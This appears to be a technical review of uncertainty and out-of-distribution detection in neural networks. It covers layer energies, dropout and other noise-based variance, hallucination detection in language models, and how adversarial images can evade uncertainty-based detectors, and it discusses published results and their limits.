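Later layers can lose information about the input but can't regain it, so measuring energy in an earlier layer might be a simple way to avoid collapse. Postels and colleagues tested this on several image classifiers. For each layer they examined, they fitted a mixture of five Gaussians to each class's activations, usually after reducing the number of dimensions. They measured uncertainty as the negative log density. This is also an energy, but its density model is more flexible than Park and Blei's single Gaussian.

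The following AUROCs are for a network trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over five training runs.

| Test images | Layer 1 | Layer 9 | Layer 19 | Layer 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.042 | 0.029 | 0.091 | 0.736 |
| Photographs from STL-10 | 0.790 | 0.871 | 0.821 | 0.651 |
| CIFAR-10 with added noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |
| CIFAR-10 rotated by 90° | 0.553 | 0.517 | 0.543 | 0.757 |
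| CIFAR-10 flipped vertically | 0.519 | 0.513 | 0.537 | 0.714 |

In layer 9, a house number had a higher energy than a CIFAR-10 photograph in only 3 per cent of pairs. The classifier's hidden layers fail here in the same way as the normalising flows, but the failure depends on which dataset is familiar. When Postels and colleagues trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.991 in the first layer and 0.907 in the last.

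Energy in the early layers also failed to distinguish rotated and flipped photographs from unaltered ones. These layers detect edges and textures, most of which remain common when a picture is upside down. But their energy distinguished photographs with added noise perfectly, because noise changes these small patterns. The last layer, which has only ten activations, responded more to what the picture showed. It was the only one of the four layers in which house numbers usually had higher energy than CIFAR-10 photographs.

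Whether the results for STL-10 count as a success depends on what "unfamiliar" means. Nine of its ten classes also occur in CIFAR-10, so most of its photographs show familiar kinds of object and differ mainly in where they come from. The early layers were better at detecting this difference, which is useful for recognizing images from a new source, but most of these detections are false alarms if the aim is only to find new kinds of object.

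Postels and colleagues call the early layers more conservative because their energies rose after small changes to the input. Energies in deeper layers behaved more like the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout or from several separately trained networks. They explain the difference with an inequality under which the entropy of the activations, a measure of how unpredictable they are, cannot increase from one layer to the next. The inequality holds for activations with a finite number of possible values but can fail for continuous ones, since doubling every activation in a layer raises the entropy without adding information. It is therefore a reasonable guide to how much information each layer can keep, but it doesn't determine how energies from different layers compare.

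Guglielmo and Masana (2025), in *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found that the best layer varies with the test. They computed each layer's energy as −log Σᵢ exp(aᵢ) from its activations aᵢ, not from a density fitted to the training activations. For new classes, the best layers tended to be late in the network. For corrupted versions of familiar images, early layers also did well. In some of the strongest layers, unfamiliar images had lower energies than familiar ones, and the paper reported the AUROC for whichever direction worked.

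For a network trained on CIFAR-10, choosing the best layer for each test dataset raised the average AUROC on clearly different images from 0.912, using only the output scores, to 0.960. This choice required knowing the correct answers. Without them, the best of three methods for automatically combining the energies of all the layers reached only 0.890, which was worse than ignoring the hidden layers. The hidden layers contained useful information, but these methods could not extract it without advance knowledge of what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

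This is also a problem for the total energy in Park and Blei's Proposition 1, which adds up the energies of all layers. Wide layers dominate the sum. Under the Gaussian assumptions, the energy of a layer of 64 activations has a standard deviation of 5.7, compared with 16 for a layer of 512. If an unfamiliar input raises the energy of the narrow layer by three standard deviations and lowers that of the wide layer by one, the changes are +17 and −16, so the total hardly changes even though the change in the narrow layer is a clear signal. Park and Blei's detector avoids this problem because it uses only the last convolutional layer, which they chose for its high-level information about image content.

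### Can a classifier answer the question at all?

Li and colleagues conclude that there is no simple remedy, because detectors built on a classifier answer the wrong question. An energy or a distance shows whether the activations are unusual. The user wants to know whether the input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, the odds that it does are a constant times

p(x | unfamiliar)/p(x | familiar).

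Energy is the negative log of the density of familiar inputs and doesn't measure the density of unfamiliar ones. Ranking inputs by energy therefore matches ranking them by their odds of being unfamiliar only if unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the space where the density was fitted. Inputs spread evenly in one layer are usually spread unevenly in another, so choosing a layer also involves guessing which unfamiliar inputs will occur.

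The most useful directions within a layer also depend on which unfamiliar inputs are being detected. Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis method to the components of the activations that best separated familiar images from one set of unfamiliar ones. This raised its AUROC by more than 0.10 on average, but the components that worked best for one set made detection worse on others.

They make a related argument against using epistemic uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, a model becomes certain of its parameters, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, even for unfamiliar inputs. In an experiment with three classes, a Bayesian output layer became worse at detecting such inputs as the training set grew. This argument is weaker against a detector that uses only the ranking of the variances. In Bayesian linear regression, for example, more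 data eventually shrink the variance due to the weights by the same factor at every input, so the ranking stays the same. The experiment used the highest class probability as its score, which also reflects overlap between the classes. As epistemic uncertainty shrinks, that overlap increasingly determines the score.

Training on more varied data is the most practical response. Li and colleagues accept that networks trained on many classes usually detect unfamiliar inputs better, because they have learned more features. They found a narrower benefit from adding an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, correctly put bottles and cans in that class but did not reliably do so with hamsters and mice, which are more like the familiar classes.

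Postels and colleagues had already questioned whether detecting every unfamiliar input is the right goal. They argue that epistemic uncertainty should be high only for unfamiliar inputs on which the network performs worse. If a network recognises a cat in unusual light, its activations may reasonably resemble those for familiar images, and flagging the input would not help. Li and colleagues also distinguish between handling changed inputs correctly and detecting them. But this argument does not apply to the dogs that their classifier mapped onto cats. The classifier had no class for dogs, so its answers for those images had to be wrong, and the energy of their activations gave almost no indication of this.

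## How well do variance and energy pick out unfamiliar inputs in experiments?

Many experiments measure only whether an uncertainty score is higher for wrong answers, or whether it makes a network's stated confidence match how often the network is right. A score can be useful in either way without indicating that an input is unfamiliar. Testing for unfamiliarity requires comparing scores on familiar inputs with scores on inputs from a different source.

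### Calibration on familiar inputs

Park and Blei found high variance in the gap of their toy regression, but the evidence is a single plot of one dataset, for networks with one hidden layer of 50 units. The plot includes three rival methods but not Monte Carlo dropout, and they did not measure how closely the variance matches the density.

The experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 measured calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. If a network assigns 90 per cent confidence to 100 predictions and 85 are correct, that group has a gap of 0.05. Each network made 25 passes per image, and the average of the results gave its class probabilities.

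The comparison methods were Monte Carlo dropout, independent Gaussian weights, variational dropout (multiplicative Gaussian noise on each layer's output) and Rank-1 networks (multiplicative noise on both the input and the output of each layer). The comparison on a larger network also included the spectral-normalised Gaussian process (SNGP). The table gives the calibration errors.

| Method | Small network, CIFAR-10 | Small network, CIFAR-100 | Large network, CIFAR-10 | Large network, CIFAR-100 |
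|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.310 | 0.260 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.013 | 0.033 |
| Variational dropout | 0.013 | 0.051 | 0.012 | 0.036 |
| Rank-1 network | 0.017 | 0.041 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| SNGP | – | – | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| Density uncertainty layers | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.029 |

Density uncertainty layers reduced the error to about a third of the best competing method's or less in the small network, but had almost no advantage in the large one. With the mixture energy, which takes less computation, their error on CIFAR-100 was 0.032, no better than the Rank-1 network's.

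All these test images came from the training distribution, so the table contains no evidence about unfamiliar ones. A network can also improve its calibration by lowering its confidence in the same way for every image, which would not help identify unusual ones.

Park and Blei's regression benchmarks have the same limitation, because they chose the test examples at random from the same datasets as the training examples. Density uncertainty layers gave the test data the highest likelihood on six of nine datasets, but the margin over Rank-1 networks was often small. On Boston house prices, the average negative log-likelihood was 2.52 for density uncertainty layers and 2.59 for Rank-1 networks, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 between random splits. Monte Carlo dropout was further behind, at 2.79.

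### House numbers as unfamiliar images

Park and Blei tested detection by showing house numbers from SVHN to small networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the AUROC over three training runs.

| Method | Score | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian weights | highest class probability | 0.830 ± 0.014 | 0.640 ± 0.017 |
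| Monte Carlo dropout | highest class probability | 0.832 ± 0.010 | 0.666 ± 0.009 |
| Variational dropout | highest class probability | 0.866 ± 0.018 | 0.677 ± 0.052 |
| Rank-1 network | highest class probability | 0.880 ± 0.001 | 0.681 ± 0.047 |
| Density uncertainty layers | energy | 0.893 ± 0.056 | 0.800 ± 0.024 |

Park and Blei scored their own network by how far the energy in the last convolutional layer was from its average on familiar images. They scored the other networks by the highest class probability, treating a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity. They did not score any network by its variance, so the experiment does not show whether a variance tied to energy detects unfamiliar images.

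The comparison also mixes the effect of the new layers with that of the new score. Two calculations on the trained networks could have separated these effects. One would score the density uncertainty network by its highest class probability. The other would fit a Gaussian to the last convolutional layer of the dropout network and use the Gaussian's energy as the score.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the lead over the Rank-1 network is 0.013, much less than the standard deviation of 0.056 between runs. With CIFAR-100, the lead is 0.119, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

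Park and Blei don't report whether the house numbers had above- or below-average energy. In the CIFAR-10 classifier that Postels and colleagues examined, house numbers had lower energy than familiar photographs in the early and middle layers. If the same was true in Park and Blei's experiment, a variance proportional to the energy would have ranked the house numbers as more familiar than the photographs, even though the energy score detected them.

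### Wrong answers are a different target

Class probabilities may have done so much worse after training on CIFAR-100 because they respond to difficulty as well as to unfamiliarity. Suppose a score shows only whether the network's answer is right or wrong. A CIFAR network is always wrong about a house number, since it has no class for digits. The score therefore separates a house number from an ordinary photograph unless the network also misclassifies the photograph, in which case the two scores tie and the AUROC counts the pair as half a success.

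The Rank-1 network classified 92.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a score that perfectly predicted its errors would have an AUROC of 1 − 0.078/2 = 0.96 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 68.0 per cent, which lowers that AUROC to 0.84. Energy doesn't directly measure how hard two classes are to tell apart, so its AUROC may fall less when the familiar task becomes harder.

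Detecting errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs differ even more when a network can answer some unfamiliar inputs correctly. For example, if half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and the network is wrong about 20 per cent of the familiar ones and 40 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, a score that detected every error without a false alarm would have an AUROC of only 0.60 for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would have an AUROC of only 0.62 for detecting errors.

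Whether a method should detect errors or unfamiliar inputs depends on its use. Sending doubtful cases to a person requires finding errors, whether or not the input is unusual. Noticing a new kind of malicious software, or deciding which data to collect next, requires finding unfamiliar inputs, even those the network answers correctly.

### Spread that follows the length of the activations

A dropout network's activations can spread out less across repeated passes of an unfamiliar image than of a familiar one. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues (2022) observed this in *Out of Distribution Data Detection Using Dropout Bayesian Neural Networks*, using a small classifier of handwritten digits with a dropout rate of 0.1 before every layer. They passed each image through the network repeatedly and measured the largest distance between any two passes' activations in each layer. The unfamiliar images were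 letters in many typefaces, taken from the notMNIST dataset.

After ten rounds of training, the letters had less spread in the last layer than the digits did. After 100 rounds, the result was closer to the desired order, in which letters have more spread, but the two groups still overlapped a good deal. Accuracy on digits was 98.85 per cent after ten rounds and 98.82 per cent after 100, so it did not indicate which group had more spread. With spectral normalisation, the letters had less spread than the digits even after 100 rounds.

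Nguyen and colleagues trace the problem to the length of the activation vectors. The squared distance between two vectors u and v is

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2‖u‖‖v‖ cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. At a fixed angle, doubling both lengths doubles the distance. The letters produced shorter vectors than the digits, as one would expect if they activated the learned features weakly. When Nguyen and colleagues plotted spread against average length, the relationship was nearly identical for letters and digits, so the spread added little to what the length already showed.

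This plot comes close to comparing variance with energy for individual inputs, because half the squared length of a vector is its Gaussian energy when Σ is the identity matrix. By this crude measure, the spread roughly followed energy, but the unfamiliar images had lower energy than the familiar ones, contrary to the assumption that unfamiliar inputs have high energy. The plot doesn't match the bounds exactly, because it uses the network's outputs instead of its hidden activations, and the largest distance between passes instead of the variance.

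Variance also depends on how many layers use dropout. In a simulated two-layer network, the length of the final vector had a variance of 3,328 with dropout in only the first layer, 3,124 with dropout in only the second, and 4,526 with dropout in both. Nguyen and colleagues argue that variation carried over from earlier layers obscures the signal in the distances. This may well blur the difference between two groups of images, but it doesn't explain the reversed order in the digit network, which requires the unfamiliar images to have shorter vectors.

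They instead measure spread with the cosine distance, 1 − cos θ, which ignores length. The vectors (10, 0) and (8, 6) are 6.3 apart, but their cosine distance is only 0.2. The much shorter vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are 1.4 apart and have a cosine distance of 1. With this measure, the letters had more spread than the digits after just ten rounds of training. This works because the cosine distance removes the part of the spread that grows with length, which is also the part that follows the crude energy.

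Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the new measure helped with detection by combining the cosine spread of every layer with three ordinary scores based on the output probabilities. They trained a second classifier on these numbers to separate digits from images in one unfamiliar dataset, then tested it on other unfamiliar datasets. With 1,000 training images of each kind and a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees), adding the cosine spread raised the AUROC from 0.956–0.964 to 0.978–0.988.

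Spectral normalisation alone could achieve much of this. Using only the output scores, it raised the AUROC of a simpler classifier, logistic regression, from 0.960–0.973 to 0.982–0.988. Adding the cosine spread changed each result by at most 0.003.

The gains were larger outside images. For a network that identifies six European languages, the cosine spread improved the detection of text in other languages by 0.06 on average and by 0.15 at most. By this measure, Catalan, which resembles French and Italian, was less unfamiliar than Basque, while a standard score based on the output probabilities hardly separated the two. For a malware detector, the AUROC on older files from a Brazilian bank rose from 0.724 to 0.839 with a random forest and 100 examples of each kind. On malware families missing from training, it rose only from 0.757 to 0.791.

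All these detectors learned from some examples of unfamiliar inputs, in some cases only ten. A detector can learn from such examples which direction of change matters, so the results do not show that a wide spread identifies unfamiliar inputs when no examples are available.

### Variance and density on the same test images

In *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation*, Sarhangzadeh, Shebly and Oner (2026) inject noise by picking one of two activation functions at random for each unit on each pass, rather than by removing activations or adding random numbers to them. They do this both during training and afterwards. For image classifiers with ReLU units, the second function is SiLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU that multiplies a number z by 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Their score is the variance of the class probabilities over five passes.

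If the two functions give values a and b for the same weighted sum, and the unit chooses the second with probability p, the variance it adds is

p(1 − p)(a − b)².

Sarhangzadeh and colleagues use p = 0.5, which makes the variance as large as possible. ReLU and SiLU differ by at most about 0.28, at weighted sums near 1.28 and −1.28, so the variance of a unit is at most 0.019. At a weighted sum of 6 it is about 0.00006, roughly 350 times smaller. The noise fades as activations become more extreme, whereas in a density uncertainty layer it grows. If the unit's activation is unbounded, no lower bound of the form V ≥ cE can hold.

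The method nevertheless detected unfamiliar images well. The table compares its AUROC with those of three other methods. Deep deterministic uncertainty measures the density of a network's activations without injecting noise. The ensemble uses the variance between the predictions of five separately trained networks. The first four rows are for classifiers. In the last three, the networks label every pixel of an image, and the score is the average over pixels.

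| Familiar images → unfamiliar images | Dropout variance | Density of activations | Ensemble variance | Switching variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → house numbers | 0.842 | 0.852 | 0.919 | 0.951 |
| MiniImageNet → CIFAR-100 | 0.816 | 0.842 | 0.841 | 0.864 |
| Blood cells → tissue samples | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.990 |
| Tissue samples → blood cells | 0.894 | 0.884 | 0.860 | 0.949 |
| Roads → roads from another source | 0.531 | 0.546 | 0.573 | 0.567 |
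| Retinal vessels → another retinal dataset | 0.822 | 0.860 | 0.896 | 0.905 |
| Brain tissue → another microscope dataset | 0.873 | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.954 |

Here the signal is variance, unlike in Park and Blei's table. Activation density did better than dropout variance in six of the seven comparisons, usually by a small margin, and switching variance did better than density in all seven. Good detection therefore doesn't require a built-in connection between noise and energy, at least on these datasets.

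The table cannot show whether the images with high variance also had low density, because the scores come from different networks and an AUROC summarises a whole dataset. Testing this would require computing both quantities for each image in the same network and correlating them. Park and Blei's network would suit this test because it had both an energy model and injected noise, but they do not report the correlation.

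The margins over dropout call for some caution. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues set the dropout rate to 0.2 in every network, whereas Park and Blei tried several rates on CIFAR-10 and settled on 0.1. Five passes are also very few. If the outputs are Gaussian, a variance estimated from five passes has a relative error of about 70 per cent for a single output, although averaging over classes or pixels reduces it. More passes might help both methods, but not necessarily by the same amount.

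Small differences between individual results are also unreliable. The main text gives averages over three training runs for CIFAR-10 and for the networks that label pixels, but the supplement states that every result comes from one run. In one of the paper's checks, the negative log-likelihood on CIFAR-10 was 0.162 with five passes and 0.176 with ten. Averaging more passes cannot make the expected value of this measure worse, so the increase must be due to chance, and it suggests how much chance variation to expect. The gap of 0.109 between switching and dropout on house numbers is probably too large to be due to chance, but the gap of 0.001 between switching and the ensemble on blood cells is too small to show a difference.

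Sarhangzadeh and colleagues also measured how well the variance at each pixel matched the errors there. In the two datasets compared here, a higher correlation with error did not mean better detection of unfamiliar images. For road maps, the correlation was 0.80, but the AUROC for detecting road images from another source was only 0.567. For brain tissue, the correlation was 0.43 and the AUROC was 0.954.

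In a toy regression in the same paper, the variance rose outside the range of the training data, but it also rose inside that range wherever the measurements were noisier. Sarhangzadeh and colleagues present this as a strength, and state that their variance does not distinguish noise in the data from lack of data. For a user who wants to detect unfamiliar inputs, high variance where noisy examples are plentiful is a false alarm.

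### Skipping parts of an object detector

Stochastic depth, another kind of noise, randomly skips whole blocks of a residual network. If it keeps a block with probability q and divides the block's output F by q, the variance is F²(1 − q)/q. This variance has no positive lower bound in terms of energy, even for a single linear unit, because when F = w·h is zero, skipping the block changes nothing, however improbable h is.

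Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, tested stochastic depth in three networks that find and label objects in photographs. They mainly measured errors and calibration. To see whether the uncertainty score identified errors, they removed detections step by step, starting with the most uncertain, and averaged the precision of the rest over the whole process. For the detector YOLOv8x, this average was 0.778 with stochastic depth and 0.668 with dropout. The calibration error fell from 0.060 to 0.035, but detection became slightly worse.

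These numbers partly reflect the choice of settings. Müller and colleagues tried many settings for each method and picked the best compromise using the same photographs they report results on. They set the minimum confidence for counting a detection at 0.20 for stochastic depth and 0.15 for dropout, and found that this threshold affected the results more than anything else they varied. For Faster R-CNN, an older detector, stochastic depth again ranked errors better but had worse calibration, 0.247 against 0.213.

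Their score is the entropy of the class probabilities averaged over the passes, not the predictive variance. This entropy is high whenever the averaged probabilities are spread over several classes, even if all the passes agree. Good results with this score could therefore come from ambiguity in the photographs alone, without any contribution from the noise.

The test in these experiments that came closest to using unfamiliar inputs showed familiar kinds of object in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, sketches and tattoos, among other changes. With dropout in Faster R-CNN, the average entropy nearly doubled, from 0.80 on ordinary photographs to 1.57 on tattoos. In YOLOv8x, it rose only about 22 per cent, from 0.0092 to 0.0112, while the standard measure of detection quality fell by more than two thirds. The two detectors use different forms of entropy, so only the relative changes are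 comparable. Stochastic depth gave nearly the same results.

Entropy did not always rise when performance fell, either. Faster R-CNN with dropout scored lower on sketches (0.059) than on handmade objects (0.102), but its entropy was also lower on sketches. Müller and colleagues report only averages for each type of image, so AUROC cannot be determined from these results. A 22 per cent rise in the average could come from two groups of images whose values hardly overlap or from two whose values overlap almost completely.

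### Additive noise on a simple problem

The theory predicts that additive noise is a poor signal of unfamiliarity. Perski's (2026) bachelor's thesis from Leiden, *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning via Predictive Coding*, tested this on a regression problem with one input. The thesis concerns predictive coding, a way of training networks in which each layer adjusts its weights using only its own prediction error. Predictive coding already models each hidden activation as a Gaussian random variable, so sampling from the network amounts to adding Gaussian noise to the activations.

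Perski tested whether uncertainty grew away from the training data. Additive noise did not seem to give meaningful uncertainty under either predictive coding or ordinary training. Perski attributes this to the variance from additive noise depending only weakly on the input, which is consistent with the formulas for a linear unit. Monte Carlo dropout worked about equally well under both training methods, but held up better under predictive coding as the networks became deeper.

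This supports the prediction, but one toy problem is weak evidence. The test also favours dropout, because dropout's variance tends to grow with distance from the origin regardless of where the training data lie. A gap in the middle of the data would be a harder test, and dropout did badly on it in experiments by Foong and colleagues and by Djupskås and colleagues.

### Noise inside language models

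Additive noise has been more useful in language models, where the aim was to detect hallucinations, which are plausible but incorrect answers. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each token at random from a distribution. The usual method is to ask the same question several times and check how much the answers disagree. Liu and colleagues also add noise to the hidden activations, so the model itself changes slightly from one answer to the next.

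The experiment with Llama-2-7B-chat, which has 32 layers, adds noise in layers 20 to 32. Before each answer, it draws a random number between 0 and α for every position in the activation vector, then adds the same numbers in all these layers and at every token until the answer is complete. This is roughly equivalent to slightly changing the constants that the layers add to their sums. The noise averages α/2 rather than zero, so part of its effect is a fixed shift instead of random variation.

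Ten answers to each question give the score, which is the entropy of the final results:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ,

where pⱼ is the share of answers that end in result j. It is zero if all ten agree. If two out of three answers end in 3 and one ends in 4, the entropy is 0.64. Only the final number counts, so two answers with different reasoning and the same result do not disagree.

The main test used 1,319 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. A problem counted as a hallucination if most of the ten answers were wrong. In the paper's February 2025 version, adding noise raised AUROC from 0.716 to 0.761 but barely changed the share of problems solved by majority vote, which was 23.6 per cent without noise and 24.1 per cent with it. The size of the noise in this comparison, α, is 0.07 in the paper's text but 0.05 in its table of results.

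The injected noise carries some information of its own. Liu and colleagues made the model always choose its most probable token, so noise in the activations was the only source of disagreement. The entropy still tended to be higher for wrong answers. Across problems, this entropy had a correlation of 0.58 with the entropy from random token choice alone. The two sources therefore overlap only partly, which helps explain why using both worked better than random token choice alone.

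The benefit varied with the kind of question. Across five language models, noise raised the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.07 on the mathematics problems and by 0.01 to 0.03 on common-sense questions. On the factual questions in TriviaQA, the gain was at most 0.02, and for one model it was practically zero. The noise may not mainly reveal gaps in what a model has learned, since we might then expect it to help most with factual questions. It may help more with mathematics because a small disturbance has many chances to change the result of a long calculation.

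Liu and colleagues interpret the disagreement caused by noise as epistemic uncertainty. They add noise of the same size to every activation they perturb, regardless of how much that activation varied in training, and suggest choosing the size on a validation set. Their results show that wrong answers are more sensitive to small disturbances, which is useful whatever the cause. A model may be sensitive because the problem is new to it or because it has learned an unreliable way of solving a common type of problem.

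The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it compares right and wrong answers within one dataset. One could instead compare the model's correct answers on familiar and unfamiliar subjects. If the noise still caused more disagreement on the unfamiliar subjects, that disagreement would reflect something other than error.

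## Does the signal hold against inputs chosen to mislead it?

The unfamiliar images in these experiments came from other datasets, and nobody had altered them to get past a detector. An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make the network err, with changes a person would barely notice. For small colour photographs, researchers often limit the change in each pixel value to 8/255, about 3 per cent of its range. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found that changes of this size cut a dropout network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94 to 4 per cent.

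An AUROC is an average over pairs of inputs, so a detector can score well and still miss some unfamiliar ones. An opponent needs only one miss and can search for it. A proven bound is therefore more valuable than a good average, because it holds for every input, including any the opponent picks. But the bound only establishes what follows from high energy, so an opponent can look for a low-energy input that the network still gets wrong.

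### Density and dropout variance together

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, tried to detect adversarial images with both a density estimate and dropout variance. If the network assigns an image x to class t, their density estimate is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖²/σ²),

where h is the last hidden layer and the sum covers the training images of class t. Its negative logarithm is an energy that is low near any group of training images from that class, unlike a Gaussian energy centred at zero. For the variance, they ran each image 50 times with a dropout rate of 0.5 and averaged the variances of the class probabilities.

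They expected the two signals to catch different cases. An adversarial image far from the training images of the class it is mistaken for has low density. One that is close to those images but also near the boundary between the classes may have normal density, but the dropout passes should disagree. They expected serious difficulty detecting an image close to the wrong class and far from the boundary.

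A logistic regression trained on labelled adversarial images combined the two signals. It was used to distinguish adversarial images from ordinary images and from images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes. Across all attacks, its AUROC was 0.926 for handwritten digits, 0.855 for CIFAR-10 and 0.902 for house numbers.

Feinman and colleagues showed the separate results for each signal only as curves. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) repeated the comparison with similar networks and reported the results as numbers. In the table for CIFAR-10, the two percentages come from Feinman and colleagues, and the AUROCs come from the later paper.

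| Attack | Variance rose | Density fell | AUROC, variance | AUROC, density | AUROC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.705 | 0.649 | 0.704 |
| Many steps, stopping at the first error | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.816 | 0.684 | 0.813 |
| Many steps, continuing past the first error | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| Changing a few influential pixels | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.874 | 0.858 | 0.889 |
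| Searching for the smallest change | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.914 | 0.914 | 0.938 |

Combining the two signals helped only slightly. Across three datasets and five attacks, it raised the AUROC by at most 0.043 over the better single signal, and in four of the 15 cases the AUROC was slightly lower.

In the third row, the variance fell for 96 per cent of the images, yet the detector's AUROC was 0.973. The detector had trained on images from the same attack, so it could learn that low variance was suspicious. When it had trained only on the one-step attack, where high variance was the warning sign, its AUROC on these images was 0.027. The ranking by variance was almost the same, but the detector now treated low variance as normal. A user who treats high variance as a sign of unfamiliarity would make the same mistake.

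*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces* suggests that this attack pushes images so far past the class boundary that dropping half the units no longer changes the answer. Measuring uncertainty by the variance of class probabilities adds to the effect. Suppose the lead of one class over another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 over the passes. Multiplying all the activations before a linear output by five raises the mean to 10 and the standard deviation to 2.5. The variance of the lead rises 25-fold, but the variance of the probability falls from 0.0032 to about 0.00006, because nearly every pass now gives a probability close to 1.

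### Entropy, mutual information and gaps

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, asked which summary of the dropout passes responds to adversarial images. One candidate is the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, the score that Müller and colleagues used for object detectors, which an ambiguous image alone can raise. The mutual information removes the part due to ambiguity:

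mutual information = entropy of the average − average entropy of the passes.

In the small example network, dropout gave class A probabilities of about 1.00, 0.98, 1.00 and 0.50. The entropy of their average is 0.39 and their average entropy is 0.20, so the mutual information, which is the difference, is 0.19. Smith and Gal show that replacing log p by p − 1 in the formula turns the mutual information into the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. They offer this as a reason the variance had worked in earlier research. The approximation is rough, since the variances here sum to only 0.09.

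One experiment compared entropy and mutual information on blends of handwritten digits. Averaging the pixels of two digits gives an unrealistic picture, while averaging their codes in an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and reconstructs them) gives a realistic but ambiguous one. Entropy was high for both kinds of blend, but mutual information rose clearly only for the unrealistic kind.

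Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the average prediction, so an attacker who makes the network confident in a wrong answer also forces the mutual information down. Similarly, the variance of a probability with mean q̂ is at most q̂(1 − q̂). If two classes have average probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the mutual information is at most 0.056 nats and the variance at most 0.0099. These limits hold for any kind of noise.

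Smith and Gal also looked for where such confident errors occur. They used an autoencoder to compress images of digits to two numbers each, then reconstructed an image from each point on that plane and measured the dropout uncertainty there. The map had holes, which are regions far from the training data where the network was confident about meaningless images. It classified one of these images as a 2. Smith and Gal attribute the holes to dropout exploring only one of the many sets of weights that fit the data, and suggest that attacks may exploit them. Combining dropout passes from several separately trained networks filled some of the holes.

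In the main experiment, a large network classified photographs of cats and dogs, with dropout just before its last layer. For many-step attacks, the mutual information had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.73. The entropy's AUROCs stayed below 0.08, so the network was usually more confident about adversarial photographs than about ordinary ones. For one-step attacks, the mutual information did little better than chance.

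Even this moderate success seems to have come from errors in the code. Feng and colleagues found that the published code cropped the noisy photographs wrongly, applied the softmax function twice and let information leak between test images processed together. After they corrected these mistakes, detection was no better than random, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy.

### Opponents who know about the detector

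Later work defeated detectors of this kind when the attacker knew about them. Feng and colleagues then measured how badly dropout and other approximate Bayesian methods fail against such attackers. They mixed equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, rejected the most uncertain ones first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. A perfect detector would score about 87.5 per cent, a random one 50 per cent and one that always rejects the clean images first 12.5 per cent.

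An attack that aimed only for a wrong answer lowered dropout's score on CIFAR-10 to 22.9 per cent, and one that also aimed for low uncertainty lowered it to 19.7 per cent. Another attack altered images of house numbers to make a CIFAR-10 network less uncertain about them, and the score fell from 77.5 to 15.3 per cent. The network had been more uncertain about most house numbers than about familiar photographs, and small changes to the images reversed this.

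A better approximation to the posterior helped only partly. On handwritten digits, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60.2 per cent under the stronger attack, compared with 27.3 per cent for dropout. On pictures of clothing, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also fell below 50 per cent, to 41.3. All these tests used the entropy of the average prediction as the uncertainty and did not measure predictive variance directly, but the limit on the variance of a confident prediction still applies.

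Some recent papers still recommend dropout uncertainty as a warning of attacks. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) reports that it rises sharply under standard attacks on a face classifier. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (2025) reports higher uncertainty when laser scanner data contained false points, but these points were spread uniformly at random. Neither result shows what happens when the attacker also tries to keep the uncertainty low.

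*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) does test a detector against informed opponents. The detector judges a batch of images together, using one of two tests. The first compares the spread of the last hidden activations across the batch with their spread across clean images. The second adds Gaussian noise to each image and compares the covariance of the resulting activations, so it is related to predictive variance. The table gives the share of adversarial batches detected on CIFAR-10 at a 5 per cent false alarm rate. The informed opponent targets whichever test is in use.

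| Test | 10 images, ordinary attack | 10 images, informed attack | 50 images, ordinary attack | 50 images, informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread across images | 1.000 | 0.186 | 1.000 | 0.614 |
| Response to noise | 0.486 | 0.388 | 1.000 | 0.914 |
| Both | 1.000 | 0.818 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

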